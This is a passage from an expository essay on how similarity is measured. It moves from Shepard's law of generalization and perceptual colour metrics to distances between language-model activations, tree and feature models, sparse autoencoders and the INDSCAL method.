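Shepard and Kannappan (1990) outline the reasoning behind this law. Suppose an animal finds that a berry is poisonous. It assumes that the berry belongs to some "consequential" region of the perceptual space in which everything is poisonous, but it does not know the region's location, size or shape. On a single dimension, the region is an interval. If the interval has length m and contains the first berry, and all such positions are equally likely, then it also contains a berry at distance x with probability 1 − x/m (or zero if x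 is greater than m). The animal does not know m, so it averages over the possible lengths:

g(x) = ∫ₓ^∞ p(m) (1 − x/m) dm

If p(m) = m e^(−m), then g(x) = e^(−x). Other assumptions about p give somewhat different curves, but the second derivative of g is always p(x)/x, which is never negative, so all of them fall fastest at the start and none has the rounded top of a Gaussian (the bell curve).

The same argument leads to the city-block metric if the region is a rectangle whose width and height vary independently. The probabilities for the two dimensions then multiply, and e^(−x) times e^(−y) is e^(−(x + y)), where x + y is the city-block distance. If wide regions also tend to be tall, the result is closer to Euclidean distance. Shepard explained integral dimensions this way.

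Most early tests of the law used simple stimuli. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) reports support for it from 605,019 human judgements of similarity and generalisation for natural images.

The main evidence against the law comes from experiments in which people learn to identify easily confused stimuli, and their confusions often follow a Gaussian curve. Daniel Ennis suggested in 1988 that perceptual noise could explain this, and Nosofsky, whose own data had shown the Gaussian pattern, called the proposal highly promising. In this account, a stimulus produces a slightly different impression each time, and similarity falls exponentially with the distance between two impressions. Averaging over the impressions rounds off the peak of the exponential curve.

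Suppose that stimuli differ on one dimension, that similarity is e^(−d), and that noise makes the difference between two impressions vary around its true value with a standard deviation of 1. Average similarity then falls by 23 percent over the first unit of distance, 50 percent over the second, 60 percent over the third and 63 percent over the fourth. Without noise, it would fall by 63 percent over every unit. The account therefore predicts that the bell shape will disappear as stimuli become easier to tell apart.

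*The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* favours a similar reconciliation, in which the law applies only when telling the stimuli apart is not the main difficulty. It also raises the possibility that the law holds only for stimuli that have a simple map and no important part-whole structure. Both restrictions seem reasonable, but they make the law much less general.

### One table, two metrics

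The dispute over the curve also affects the choice of r, because the same judgements can support different metrics under different curves. The similarities below are made up.

| The two shapes differ in | Similarity | Distance if similarity is e^(−d) | Distance if similarity is e^(−d²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Orientation only | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.27 |

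If similarity decays exponentially with distance, the third distance is the sum of the other two, so the metric is city-block. If the decay is Gaussian, the third distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the metric is Euclidean. The similarities multiply in both cases (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), so both explanations fit these data equally well, and an analyst who assumes one of the curves in advance also determines the metric.

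Shepard (1986), in *Discrimination and Generalization in Identification and Classification*, acknowledged that Nosofsky's results seemed to contradict his own assumptions of exponential decay and a city-block metric for separable dimensions. Noise could explain both conflicts. If it had given the decay a Gaussian shape, Euclidean distance would have fitted better even if people were adding up the differences along each dimension.

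A third shape further along the same dimension can help distinguish exponential from Gaussian decay. If each neighbouring pair has a similarity of 0.5, the similarity between the first and third shapes should be 0.25 under exponential decay and about 0.06 under Gaussian decay. This test works only if the distances between neighbours add up to the distance between the first and third shapes, which may not be true for colour.

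### Colour differences that do not add up

Many measures of colour difference add up small differences to get large ones. They treat colour space as Riemannian, which means that a local rule, which can vary from place to place, gives the length of a very small step, and the distance between two distant points is the length of the shortest path between them.

Bujack, Teti and colleagues (2022), in *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space*, found that a large colour difference looks smaller than the sum of the small differences that make it up, an effect called diminishing returns. No Riemannian metric can produce this effect. If B lies on the shortest path from A to C, then the parts from A to B and from B to C must also be shortest paths, because a shortcut on either part would shorten the whole. The distance from A to C is therefore the sum of the two smaller distances, however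 the space curves.

The judgements can still obey the metric axioms. If the perceived difference were the square root of the path length, three greys spaced one unit apart would have differences of 1, 1 and 1.41, which satisfy the triangle inequality. The greys would fit on a plane, with the middle one at the corner of a right angle. Diminishing returns can therefore bend a straight row of greys into a horseshoe on an MDS map. The judgements would still not fit the Riemannian account, because the straight line from the first grey to the last would pass through points that are not colours.

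In the experiment, online participants saw three greys in a row and chose whether the left or the right one differed more from the middle one. The experiment used 320 such triads, and each received 200 to 350 responses. If differences add up and the lightness scale is right, telling a difference of 7.5 units from one of 5 should be as easy as telling a difference of 30 from one of 27.5. With diminishing returns, the second comparison is harder.

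Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, point out that the usual methods construct a perceptual scale by assuming that differences add, so they cannot test that assumption. Their method estimates two curves, one from physical to perceived lightness and one from the gap in perceived lightness to the perceived difference. If differences add, the second curve is a straight line. In their data it flattened out, and allowing for this improved predictions of held-out responses.

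In *Proximity matters*, Brainard (2022) finds the test compelling but raises two caveats. The researchers assumed that the shortest path between two greys runs through the greys in between. They also pooled responses from many people, and Brainard asks whether the pooled data could violate additivity even if no individual's data do.

A small example suggests that variation between people could make pooled accuracy fall as the differences grow, even if each person's differences add up perfectly. Suppose one person sees all differences on the dark side as 10 percent larger, and another sees all differences on the light side as 10 percent larger. With 7.5 units on the dark side and 5 on the light side, both choose the dark side. With 30 and 27.5, the first person compares 33 with 27.5 and still chooses dark, but the second compares 30 with 30.25 and chooses light. Home monitors that display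 greys differently would have the same effect.

Stark, Turton and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in a laboratory in *Toward the validation of crowdsourced experiments for lightness perception*. They tested 34 students on one calibrated screen, which removed differences between monitors, and left one student out of the analysis. A plain lightness scale predicted 63.0 percent of choices, a fitted scale 65.1 percent, and a fitted scale with diminishing returns 66.4 percent. The last improvement is the test of additivity, and it fell just short of significance (p = 0.061). The fitted curve flattened as expected, but these data were also pooled, so fitting each observer separately would better answer Brainard.

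The effect also occurs with colours other than grey. In *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, Stark, Turton and Bujack (2025) showed 755 online participants triads of colours along a line from green to pink and another from blue to orange. Allowing for diminishing returns improved predictions of their choices on both lines. However, the curve fitted to one line predicted choices on the other less well, so a single correction to existing distances would not be enough. This is also a problem for nonmetric MDS, which Brainard suggests as a tool, because it assumes one curve relates distance to dissimilarity everywhere on the map.

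Other groups are still measuring the local distances. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* reports thresholds from eight people who each completed about 12,000 trials on colours of equal brightness. Very small differences followed a Euclidean rule that changes smoothly from colour to colour. These measurements can be used to calculate shortest paths and test whether thresholds add up along them, but that test has not yet been done. Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, mapped the whole range of a standard display using differences about ten times the threshold. They note that colour space still has no generally accepted perceptual metric. Bujack, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space*, have begun to define hue, saturation and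 lightness from a metric with diminishing returns.

### Distances between activations

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance both weight every coordinate of an activation equally. A third option accounts for the model's output layer, which scores each token by the dot product of the final activation, λ, with the token's output vector, γ. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that we can multiply every γ by any invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse transpose of A, without changing any prediction. This does change the distances between tokens, so we cannot determine from the predictions which distances are right.

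Kiho Park and colleagues proposed choosing A to put concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, at right angles. They called the result the causal inner product. In practice, their method rescales the output vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the purpose of this inner product as treating probing and steering within one geometry.

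The three measures can each pick a different nearest neighbour. In this made-up example, a word has the output vector (4, 1). Across the vocabulary, the standard deviations of the first and second coordinates are 4 and 1, so the causal inner product divides the first coordinate by 4.

| Candidate | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −1) | **2.00** | 0.88 | 2.00 |
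| (8, 2) | 4.12 | **1.00** | 1.41 |
| (7, 1) | 3.00 | 0.99 | **0.75** |

When the same A is applied to final activations instead of tokens, the squared distance between two activations is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the difference between their scores for each token. Two activations are therefore close if they lead to similar scores. Unlike Euclidean distance, this measure ignores differences that have no effect on the output. But it gives a very rare token as much weight as a common one, and it applies directly only to the last layer, whereas most studies of rings and curves use earlier layers.

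Choosing a distance means deciding which changes to ignore. Rotating all the activations leaves both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity unchanged, while stretching them along one axis alters both. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a similar point about the idea that models represent concepts as directions. It argues that this is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

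### When the cosine is arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that for some linear models the cosine between two items can be almost anything. A linear model might recommend films, for example, by taking the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. For a user with the vector (2, 3), their scores are 5 and −1. If we divide the films' second coordinate by 10 and multiply the user's by 10, the scores stay the same, but the cosine between the films becomes 0.98. Rescaling the first coordinate in the same way instead would make it −0.98.

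Whether training leaves this freedom to rescale depends on its regularisation, a penalty that discourages large numbers in the model. Some penalties allow any such rescaling, while others fix one for reasons unrelated to similarity. Steck and colleagues warn that deep networks combine several kinds of regularisation, with unpredictable effects on the cosine. That is a reason for caution, but their proof covers only linear models.

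A few very large coordinates can also distort the cosine. Suppose the first coordinate of every activation is 50, and the other thousand are about 1 or −1, with no relation between one activation and the next. The cosine between any two activations is then about 2500/3500, or 0.71, even though they share only the first coordinate. Subtracting the mean fixes this, because the large coordinate is constant. If it varies, for example with a token's position in the text, it can dominate both cosine and Euclidean distance even after centring. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation prevents this, but also magnifies coordinates that are mostly noise.

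Word frequency also affects cosine similarity. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared human judgements with cosines from BERT, an early language model. Even after they allowed for words with several meanings, cosine underestimated how similar frequent words were to other words and to the same word in other sentences. Common colour names could therefore seem less alike than rare ones for reasons unrelated to colour.

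### Measuring along the curve

Modell and colleagues offer a more positive argument for the cosine. They treat a feature, such as the date, as a set of values with its own distance between them. Their first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction in the activations and that the direction changes continuously with the value. Their second is that, for nearby values, the cosine depends only on the distance d between them:

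cosine = g(d²), with g decreasing at zero

When d is small, the squared Euclidean distance (2 minus twice the cosine, for vectors of length one) is close to −2g′(0)d², so a small step has a length of about √(−2g′(0)) × d. Because the factor in front of d is the same everywhere, adding up the small steps along the curve from one value to another gives the feature's own distance along that path, multiplied by a constant. The geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest path along the manifold, is therefore reliable even though the cosine between distant values may be misleading.

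The theorem requires a similarity curve with a rounded top, like a Gaussian, so it does not cover Shepard's exponential curve, which has a sharp peak. If the cosine were e^(−d), a step of 1/n would have length about √(2/n), and n steps would add up to about √(2n), which grows without limit as the steps shrink. This matters in practice because Karkada and colleagues' theory of how models represent calendar years assumes exponential co-occurrence. A real model has a limited number of dimensions, which rounds off the peak, but the measured length could then depend on how many components the researcher keeps.

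Modell and colleagues tested their idea on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model and on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. They linked each point to its nearest neighbours and used the length of the shortest route through the links as the distance along the manifold. For dates, this distance correlated at 0.97 with distance around the calendar, even though the cosine did not follow the calendar over long distances. For colours, they found it only weakly plausible that distance along the manifold matched distance around the hue circle.

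The years lay along their curve in almost perfect order, but the distances did not match the number of years between them. Modell and colleagues then tried a logarithmic scale of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released, and the correlation was 0.99. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901.

This result is less impressive than the correlation suggests, because the researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the obvious one had failed. Some scale will always fit a smooth curve perfectly, since we can label each point with its distance along the curve. The logarithmic scale is at least simple, and testing it on a model with a different release date would show whether the date belongs in the formula.

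The distances also depend on how the researcher prepares the data. The text embeddings matched simple scales only after Modell and colleagues had reduced them to a few principal components, and the discarded components often had clear structure too. A single false link between two distant parts of the curve can create a shortcut that ruins many of the distances. Modell and colleagues note that researchers often have to remove such links by hand.

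Path lengths may still be useful for predicting what a model does, since *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that they correlate strongly with distances in the model's outputs for days and months. But straight-line distance could better match how people rate very different colours. People seem to judge a large colour difference as smaller than the sum of the small differences that make it up. Straight-line distances between points on a curve have the same property, whereas path lengths along a manifold add up by construction.

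## Is a space or a list of features the better model?

A map places items in a space with a few dimensions, whichever distance formula researchers choose. Psychologists also developed two alternatives, trees and lists of features, and found that these suit some kinds of similarity better. Interpretability researchers face the same choice. The sparse autoencoder, one of their main tools, describes activations with a list of features, even when the activations lie along a ring or a helix.

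### Trees and shared features

In an additive tree, the items are the tips of the branches, and the dissimilarity of two items is the length of the path that joins them. In 1977, Sattath and Tversky presented a program for fitting such trees. The older hierarchical clustering also produces a tree, but it requires every tip to be equally far from the root, so if whales and mice form a cluster, they must be equally similar to sharks. An additive tree avoids this by letting branches differ in length.

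Corter and Tversky (1986), in *Extended Similarity Trees*, give the condition that distances must meet to fit an additive tree. Four items can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, add the distances within the two pairs. The two larger sums must be equal. Four points spaced equally around a circle of radius 1 fail this test because their sums are 2.83, 2.83 and 4. But no Euclidean space can represent one item at distance 1 from three others that are all 2 apart, while a tree can do so by placing the first item where three branches of length 1 meet.

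Additive clustering, which Shepard and Phipps Arabie published in 1979, uses a list of features. The similarity of two items is the sum of the weights of the features they share, as in Tversky's contrast model when only shared features count. Here is an example with made-up weights:

| Feature | Weight | Piano | Radio | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in a house | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Plays music | 5 | yes | yes | no |
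| Runs on electricity | 4 | no | yes | yes |

The piano and the radio have a similarity of 1 + 5 = 6, the radio and the telephone 1 + 4 = 5, and the piano and the telephone 1. The clusters overlap because the radio belongs with both the piano and the telephone. In a tree, two clusters can overlap only if one contains the other.

Subtracting these similarities from 7 gives dissimilarities of 1, 2 and 6, which violate the triangle inequality. Subtracting them from 12 gives 6, 7 and 11, which satisfy it. Any three distances that satisfy the inequality fit a tree and a plane equally well, so it takes at least four items to tell the two models apart.

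We could also model the dissimilarity of two items as the total weight of the features that only one of them has. Sattath and Tversky proved in 1985 that this model and additive clustering can each be translated into the other. To translate this model into additive clustering, we double the weight of every feature. Then, for each item, we add a new feature that every other item has, with a weight equal to the original total for that item's features. Two items now share all the new features except the two added for them, so their similarity equals a constant minus the old dissimilarity. Two quite different lists of features therefore predict the same judgements, and we cannot tell from the judgements which list people use.

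### When neither a plane nor a tree fits

Corter and Tversky asked 39 people to rate the similarity of nine cartoon faces, which combined three head shapes with three expressions (smiling, neutral and frowning). People found each face most similar to those with the same shape or the same expression. A tree can group the faces by shape or by expression but not by both, and the tree fitted to these ratings explained only 58 percent of the variance.

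A two-dimensional map did no better, explaining 56 percent. Two dimensions might have been enough if shapes had a clear order along one axis and expressions had a clear order along the other. But for top-heavy faces, people rated a smile and a frown almost as alike (6.44 out of 9) as a neutral expression and a frown (6.67). Three options that all differ about equally form a triangle, which requires two dimensions, so two such attributes require four, and a four-dimensional map explained 99 percent.

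Corter and Tversky's own method, the extended tree, starts with a tree and adds features that cut across its branches. With one added feature for each expression, it also explained 99 percent. It used 15 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 for the four-dimensional map, not counting the map's position, orientation and size. The extended tree is the more compact description, but the faces were made by combining options from two lists, so a model based on features was bound to suit them.

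The importance of each feature depended on the task. People rated faces with the same shape as more similar (6.7 on average) than faces with the same expression (5.5). But when they had to learn a name for each face, they mixed up faces with the same expression more often than faces with the same shape, so a single list of weights could not describe both results.

Extended trees also explained more of the variance than plain trees in other data. The share rose from 62 to 90 percent for the numbers 0 to 9, from 83 to 90 percent for furniture, and from 82 to 93 percent for sports. The plain tree for the numbers had groups such as the powers of two and the multiples of three. Four of the five features that the extended tree added were runs of neighbouring numbers: 0 to 3, 0 to 4, 4 to 5, and 7 to 9. Overlapping runs like these roughly represent a number line as a list of features.

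### Planes for perception, trees for concepts

In *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll (1982) generated artificial data from two models, a plane and a tree, added noise, and fitted both models to all the data. At every noise level, the model that had generated the data fitted it better, and the plane fitted plane data about as well as the tree fitted tree data. So if one model fits real data better, it is unlikely to be only because that model is more flexible.

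They then fitted both models to about twenty sets of real data that other researchers had collected. For most sets, one model fitted clearly better than the other. The plane tended to fit better for perceptual stimuli such as colours, and the tree for conceptual categories.

The skewness of the distances and the share of long, thin triangles both helped to predict which model would fit. A tree that splits in two at three successive levels, with eight items at its tips and every branch of length 1, has 4 pairs at distance 2, 8 pairs at distance 4 and 16 pairs at distance 6, so most distances are long. Short distances are more common among eight items spaced evenly along a line, which have 7 pairs at distance 1 and only one pair at distance 7. Long, thin triangles are common in an evenly branching tree because the two longer sides of every triangle are equal.

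Skewness also depends on how people use the rating scale. Ekman's observers rated most pairs of very different colours close to zero similarity. The dissimilarities therefore crowd near the top of the scale, as they would for a tree, even though the colours form a ring.

A close fit alone is also weak evidence for a feature list. Ten items have 45 pairs, so a list with a separate feature for each pair can reproduce any set of similarities exactly. Navarro (2002), in *Representing Stimulus Similarity*, argues that researchers should weigh fit against complexity, and that spaces, trees and features each suit different domains.

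### Sharing a nearest neighbour

Another way to test a map is to count, for each item, how many others have it as their nearest neighbour. Tversky, Rinott and Newman's *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes* studies how this count behaves for random points and explores its use as a check on MDS. Their measure, centrality, is based on the average of the squared counts. It is 1 if each item is the nearest neighbour of exactly one other, and it grows as a few items become the nearest neighbours of many.

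A space with few dimensions limits how many items can share a nearest neighbour. Suppose B and C both have A as their nearest neighbour. Then BC is the longest side of the triangle ABC, so the angle at A is more than 60 degrees. Only five such angles fit around a point in a plane, so the limit there is five items. It is two on a line and twelve in three dimensions.

In 1986 Tversky and Wesley Hutchinson applied this reasoning to 100 sets of similarity data. Most perceptual data stayed within what a low-dimensional space allows, but many conceptual data sets did not. The data sets that fit worst included the name of a category along with its members. In one set of ratings, "fruit" was the nearest neighbour of 18 of the 20 fruits. A plane cannot represent this, but a tree can, by putting "fruit" on a very short branch near the centre. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* describes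 a similar study in which tree-like models did better for furniture and musical instruments, but not for lights, shapes or tones.

The limit grows so rapidly with the number of dimensions that it does not constrain activations in practice. High-dimensional data often contain hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) explains how hubs can arise even among points that carry no meaning. In 300 dimensions, random points from a bell-shaped cloud are nearly all about 25 units apart, and hardly any two are closer than 20. The average squared distance from one point to the rest equals its squared distance from the centre plus a constant. A point slightly nearer the centre is therefore slightly nearer to the others on average, and because all the distances are so similar,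 this small difference is enough to make it a hub.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of 50,000 short passages. When they compared activations with one another by Euclidean distance, they generally found meaningless hubs. They also ranked tokens by the probability each model gave them of coming next. In every model, at least one token was among the ten most likely for more than 10,000 passages in each set. These hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, and they were often good guesses. On one set of passages, the model Pythia was right 39 percent of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28 percent when it was not.

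A word's vector in a model could therefore be a hub because the word is a general term like "fruit" or because the space has many dimensions. Subtracting the mean from every vector and then scaling each to length one largely removes the advantage of being near the centre, so a hub that remains afterwards is more likely to be meaningful.

### Features that come in degrees

In 2020 Martin Hebart and colleagues published a model of 1.5 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 everyday objects. Love and Roads (2021), in *Similarity as a Window on the Dimensions of Object Representation*, summarise the result as a small set of interpretable dimensions. The model has 49 dimensions, which is few for so many objects but far too many to plot. People judged only about one in 700 of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects.

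The model gives each object a value on each dimension. No value can be negative, and a penalty in the fitting pushes most of them to zero. The similarity of objects i and j is the dot product of their values:

sᵢⱼ = Σ xᵢₖ xⱼₖ

The probability that people pick a pair as the most alike of three objects is the exponential of that pair's similarity, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all three pairs. For the similarities of 6, 5 and 1 in the earlier example, the formula predicts that people choose the telephone as the odd one out 73 percent of the time, the piano 27 percent and the radio less than 1 percent.

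The formula would be additive clustering if each value could only be zero or the square root of the feature's weight, and an ordinary space if values could be negative. Hebart's model is between the two because its values can be zero or any positive number. An object can be slightly metallic or very metallic, but two objects do not count as more alike just because neither is metallic. They would if both had negative values on that axis. Ruling out negative values also makes the dimensions harder to rotate, because most rotations would push some values below zero.

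A ring is awkward for such a model to describe. Two dimensions are enough if values can be negative, but otherwise it needs several overlapping features, each covering part of the ring. Ekman's five colour factors (violet, blue, green, yellow and red) look much like these features. Shepard's ring describes the same ratings with fewer dimensions and shows which colours are neighbours.

### Sparse autoencoders

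A sparse autoencoder produces a similar kind of list from a language model's activations. For each activation x, it computes an amount zₖ for every feature in a large learned list. No amount is negative, and most are zero. Each feature also has a direction dₖ of length one. The autoencoder adds up the directions in these amounts to rebuild the activation, and training minimises

|x − Σ zₖdₖ|² + a penalty for using many features

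Some versions have no explicit penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the largest amounts.

A sparse autoencoder resembles additive clustering, but it finds features that reconstruct activations rather than features that explain which items people consider alike. Some parts of those activations may not affect any judgement.

Activations can also be similar without sharing any features. Suppose two features have directions with a cosine of 0.6, and one activation contains one unit of the first feature while another contains one unit of the second. Additive clustering would give the activations a similarity of zero, but their dot product is 0.6. This must happen to some extent whenever there are more features than dimensions, because the directions cannot all be at right angles. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, for example, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained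 autoencoders with 32,768 or 65,536 features on activations with 4,096 dimensions.

### The case for directions

The usual motivation for sparse autoencoders is the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a single direction, the distance along that direction gives the concept's strength, and an activation is the sum of a few such directions. This is a natural description of concepts that are either present or absent, or that vary only in amount.

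Bhalla and colleagues tried to show that many concepts are more complicated. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that varied mainly in one concept, recorded the last token's activation at layer 19, and applied PCA to these activations.

| Concept | Number of prompts | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, from a hex code | about 900 | paraboloid (a bowl) |
| Day of the week | 420 | circle |
| Year | 199 | helix |
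| Country, from coordinates | about 4,000 | branching tree |
| Temperature | 150 | line |
| Age | 99 | line |
| Formality | 1,000 | line |
| Sentence length | 5,000 | line |
| Political bias | varied | one continuous dimension |

Five of the nine concepts have a single dimension, so the table also supports the linear hypothesis. A one-dimensional shape may still bend, but one direction can capture much of it. The more complicated shapes need the usual checks for horseshoe artefacts. The colour prompts also contained hex codes, and the distances between those codes place pure colours close to a ring, so the bowl may partly reflect the codes.

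Directions can represent hierarchies too. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Kiho Park and colleagues, 2025) argues that the vector for a specific concept is the vector for a more general one plus a vector at right angles to it. For example, "bird" would be "animal" plus a perpendicular vector. Park and colleagues found support for this in the Gemma and Llama 3 models, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

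A space can represent a tree if each branch has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. The squared distance between two tips is then the sum of the squared branch lengths along the path between them. If three branches of length 1 meet at a centre, the tips are at a squared distance of 1 from the centre and 2 from each other. No Euclidean space allows these numbers as plain distances, but they fit exactly as squared distances. Earlier work compared trees with maps of two or three dimensions, whereas a space with thousands of dimensions has enough separate directions for a tree's branches. In such a space, directions can also be nearly at right angles by chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. A convincing test therefore has to show that shuffled hierarchies do not give the same result.

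### How features cover a ring

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a sparse autoencoder can represent a curved shape. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the shape, and the same group is active at every point on it. In shattering, each feature covers its own part of the shape, and few features are active at once. In dilution, many overlapping features cover each part, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

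A circle centred on zero needs at least three features, although by their definition two should be enough because a circle lies in a plane. Feature amounts cannot be negative, so two features can reach only the wedge between their directions. With three features, for example 120 degrees apart, each point on the circle uses at most two of them. The circle is therefore divided into parts, with a different group of features active in each. The autoencoder could avoid this by adding a constant offset, but it has only one offset for all the shapes it must represent.

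The researchers first tested their account on artificial data, which mixed four shapes at a time from a set of 48, including circles, helices and spheres. Capture was best when the autoencoder used about four features at once, and using more led towards dilution. The best setting is hard to interpret because four of these shapes span about ten dimensions on average, so four features cannot fully represent them all. The features grouped most cleanly by shape when 8 to 16 were active.

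For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 autoencoders of five types on 500 million tokens of text and analysed only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. They then rebuilt each shape from a growing number of features. Averaged over shapes and autoencoders, accuracy levelled off only once there were many more features than the shapes had dimensions. They conclude that the autoencoders dilute the shapes. But some of the extra features may represent other differences between the prompts, such as the time of day, which also varied in the prompts for the days. Unlike with the artificial data, the researchers did not know exactly what each shape contributed in Llama.

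Individual features give clearer evidence that the shapes are divided up. For the days, different features were most active in different parts of the ring. For the years, most autoencoders had some features for the last digit, which were active for every tenth year, and others for the decade. The combined activity of the features still contains the curve, but no single feature shows it.

The division also varied between autoencoders. Their feature directions matched poorly, although the positions they gave to points along a given shape matched closely. Similarly, in the human data, different lists of features can predict the same similarities. The variation between autoencoders suggests that a feature from one of them is weak evidence of how the model itself divides up a concept.

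To recover the shape, researchers have to work out which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues tried this with nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The cosine between feature directions did not separate the three groups, but statistics on which features were active together did, including a method that also detects features that exclude each other. This was a small test, but the method then found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without researchers specifying what to look for. It also found a new group related to uncertainty in scientific measurements.

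A feature list and a curve could make different predictions about how similar two years are. A list with separate features for each last digit and each decade makes 1957 equally similar to 1962 and 1966, since it shares neither its last digit nor its decade with either. A helix that turns once every ten years puts 1957 closer to 1966, unless the helix is very stretched along its axis. If the digit features overlap, so that the one for 7 is also partly active for 6, the list makes the same prediction as the helix, much as features that cover overlapping runs of numbers approximate a number line.

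## What do the axes mean, and do they hold across people and contexts?

Analysts usually name the features in a list and would like to name the axes of a map too. But rotating a Euclidean map doesn't change its distances, so one person's similarity data fit every orientation equally well.

PCA and classical MDS set the orientation by putting the first axis along the direction in which the points vary most. That direction depends on which items the researcher picked. If Ekman had shown more reds and greens and fewer blues and yellows, the first axis of his colour map would have turned towards red-green, even though his observers' vision would have been the same.

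### Fitting outside ratings

To name a direction, researchers collect ratings of some property, such as the warmth of each colour, and predict them from the map's coordinates by regression:

rating = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

The predicted rating rises fastest in the direction (b₁, b₂), and the correlation between predicted and actual ratings measures how well the direction fits. Plomp and Levelt's direction for the simplicity of a frequency ratio is an example.

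With few items, a property can easily fit a map well by chance. A map with p dimensions explains on average p/(n − 1) of the variance in a random property of n items. In two dimensions, that is 15 percent for 14 colours and 33 percent for the seven days of the week.

A second problem is that too many directions fit, and adding more items does not solve it. Suppose hues lie evenly around a circle and their warmth follows a cosine wave, highest at orange and lowest at the opposite blue. The regression then fits perfectly, but it would fit just as well for a property with the same wave shape that peaked at purple or yellow-green. The map contains a direction for every such property, so a perfect fit gives no reason to think that people compare colours by warmth.

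Training a linear probe on activations is the same procedure with more dimensions, and it has both problems in a stronger form. Seven average activations, one for each day of the week, normally span six dimensions, so a probe can fit any seven numbers exactly. Researchers therefore have to test probes on new data. Passing this test shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses the probe's direction, or that this direction is more basic than those between it and the direction for another property.

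### Letting differences between people choose the axes

J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published a way to fix the axes without outside ratings in 1970. Their method, INDSCAL, assumes that everyone shares the same map but that each person k gives each axis r a different weight:

d²ᵢⱼₖ = Σ wₖᵣ (xᵢᵣ − xⱼᵣ)²

A large weight stretches the map along that axis for that person, and a weight of zero means that the person ignores it.

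The four points on a circle of radius 1 show why this fixes the rotation. If one person gives both axes a weight of 1, East and West are 2 apart, and so are North and South. If a second person gives the north-south axis a weight of only 0.25, East and West are still 2 apart, but North and South are only 1 apart. When the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the four points become the corners of a square with sides parallel to the axes. Changing the weights stretches or shrinks the square into a rectangle. East–West and North–South are the rectangle's diagonals, which are always equal, so no weights on the turned axes can reproduce the second person's judgements.

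If everyone had the same weights, or weights in the same proportion, the map could still turn freely.

Earlier researchers had usually averaged all the participants' tables and treated the differences as noise. In 1963, Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick proposed instead sorting people into "points of view" and making a separate map for each group. Carroll and Chang objected that this did little more than scaling each person separately, since it assumed nothing about what the maps had in common.

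C. B. Horan had already proposed the weighted model in a paper submitted in 1964 and published in 1969 (Heiser, 2016). His method was to double-centre each person's squared distances, average the resulting tables and take the eigenvectors of the average. Heiser notes that this recovers the shared map but does not fix its rotation or estimate the weights.

Carroll and Chang kept the individual tables separate. After double-centring, the entry for items i and j in person k's table is

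bᵢⱼₖ = Σ wₖᵣ xᵢᵣ xⱼᵣ

This is hard to solve directly because the unknown coordinates appear twice, so Carroll and Chang treated the two appearances as unrelated sets of coordinates. With any two of the three sets of numbers held fixed, the third can be found by ordinary linear regression. Their program solves for each set in turn and repeats until the numbers stop changing. Because the tables are symmetric, the two sets of coordinates should end up the same.

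### Colour-deficient observers

Colour vision is a good test because people with red-green colour-blindness should differ from others along one known direction. *Individual Differences in the Structure of Color Perception* (Helm and Tucker, 1960) compared how nine people with normal vision and four with a colour deficiency judged ten colour chips. Helm (1964) found that people with normal vision had very similar maps, while colour-deficient people had maps with a shorter red-green axis.

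de Leeuw (2019), in *Individual Differences Multidimensional Scaling*, refitted a version of Helm's data. It has ten people with normal vision and four with red-green deficiencies, according to R Documentation's *Helm's color data*, and two of the 14 took part twice, which makes 16 tables. When everyone had to have the same map, the stress was 0.078 (in a version of the formula without the square root). It fell to 0.046 when each person could stretch two shared axes. When each person could distort the map in any linear way, including along axes of their own, it fell only a little further, to 0.043. Stretching shared axes therefore gives 92 percent of the improvement that free distortion gives, which is good evidence that these people differ mainly along the same axes. Free distortion also makes the axes arbitrary again, because any linear change to the shared map can be undone in each person's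 own distortion.

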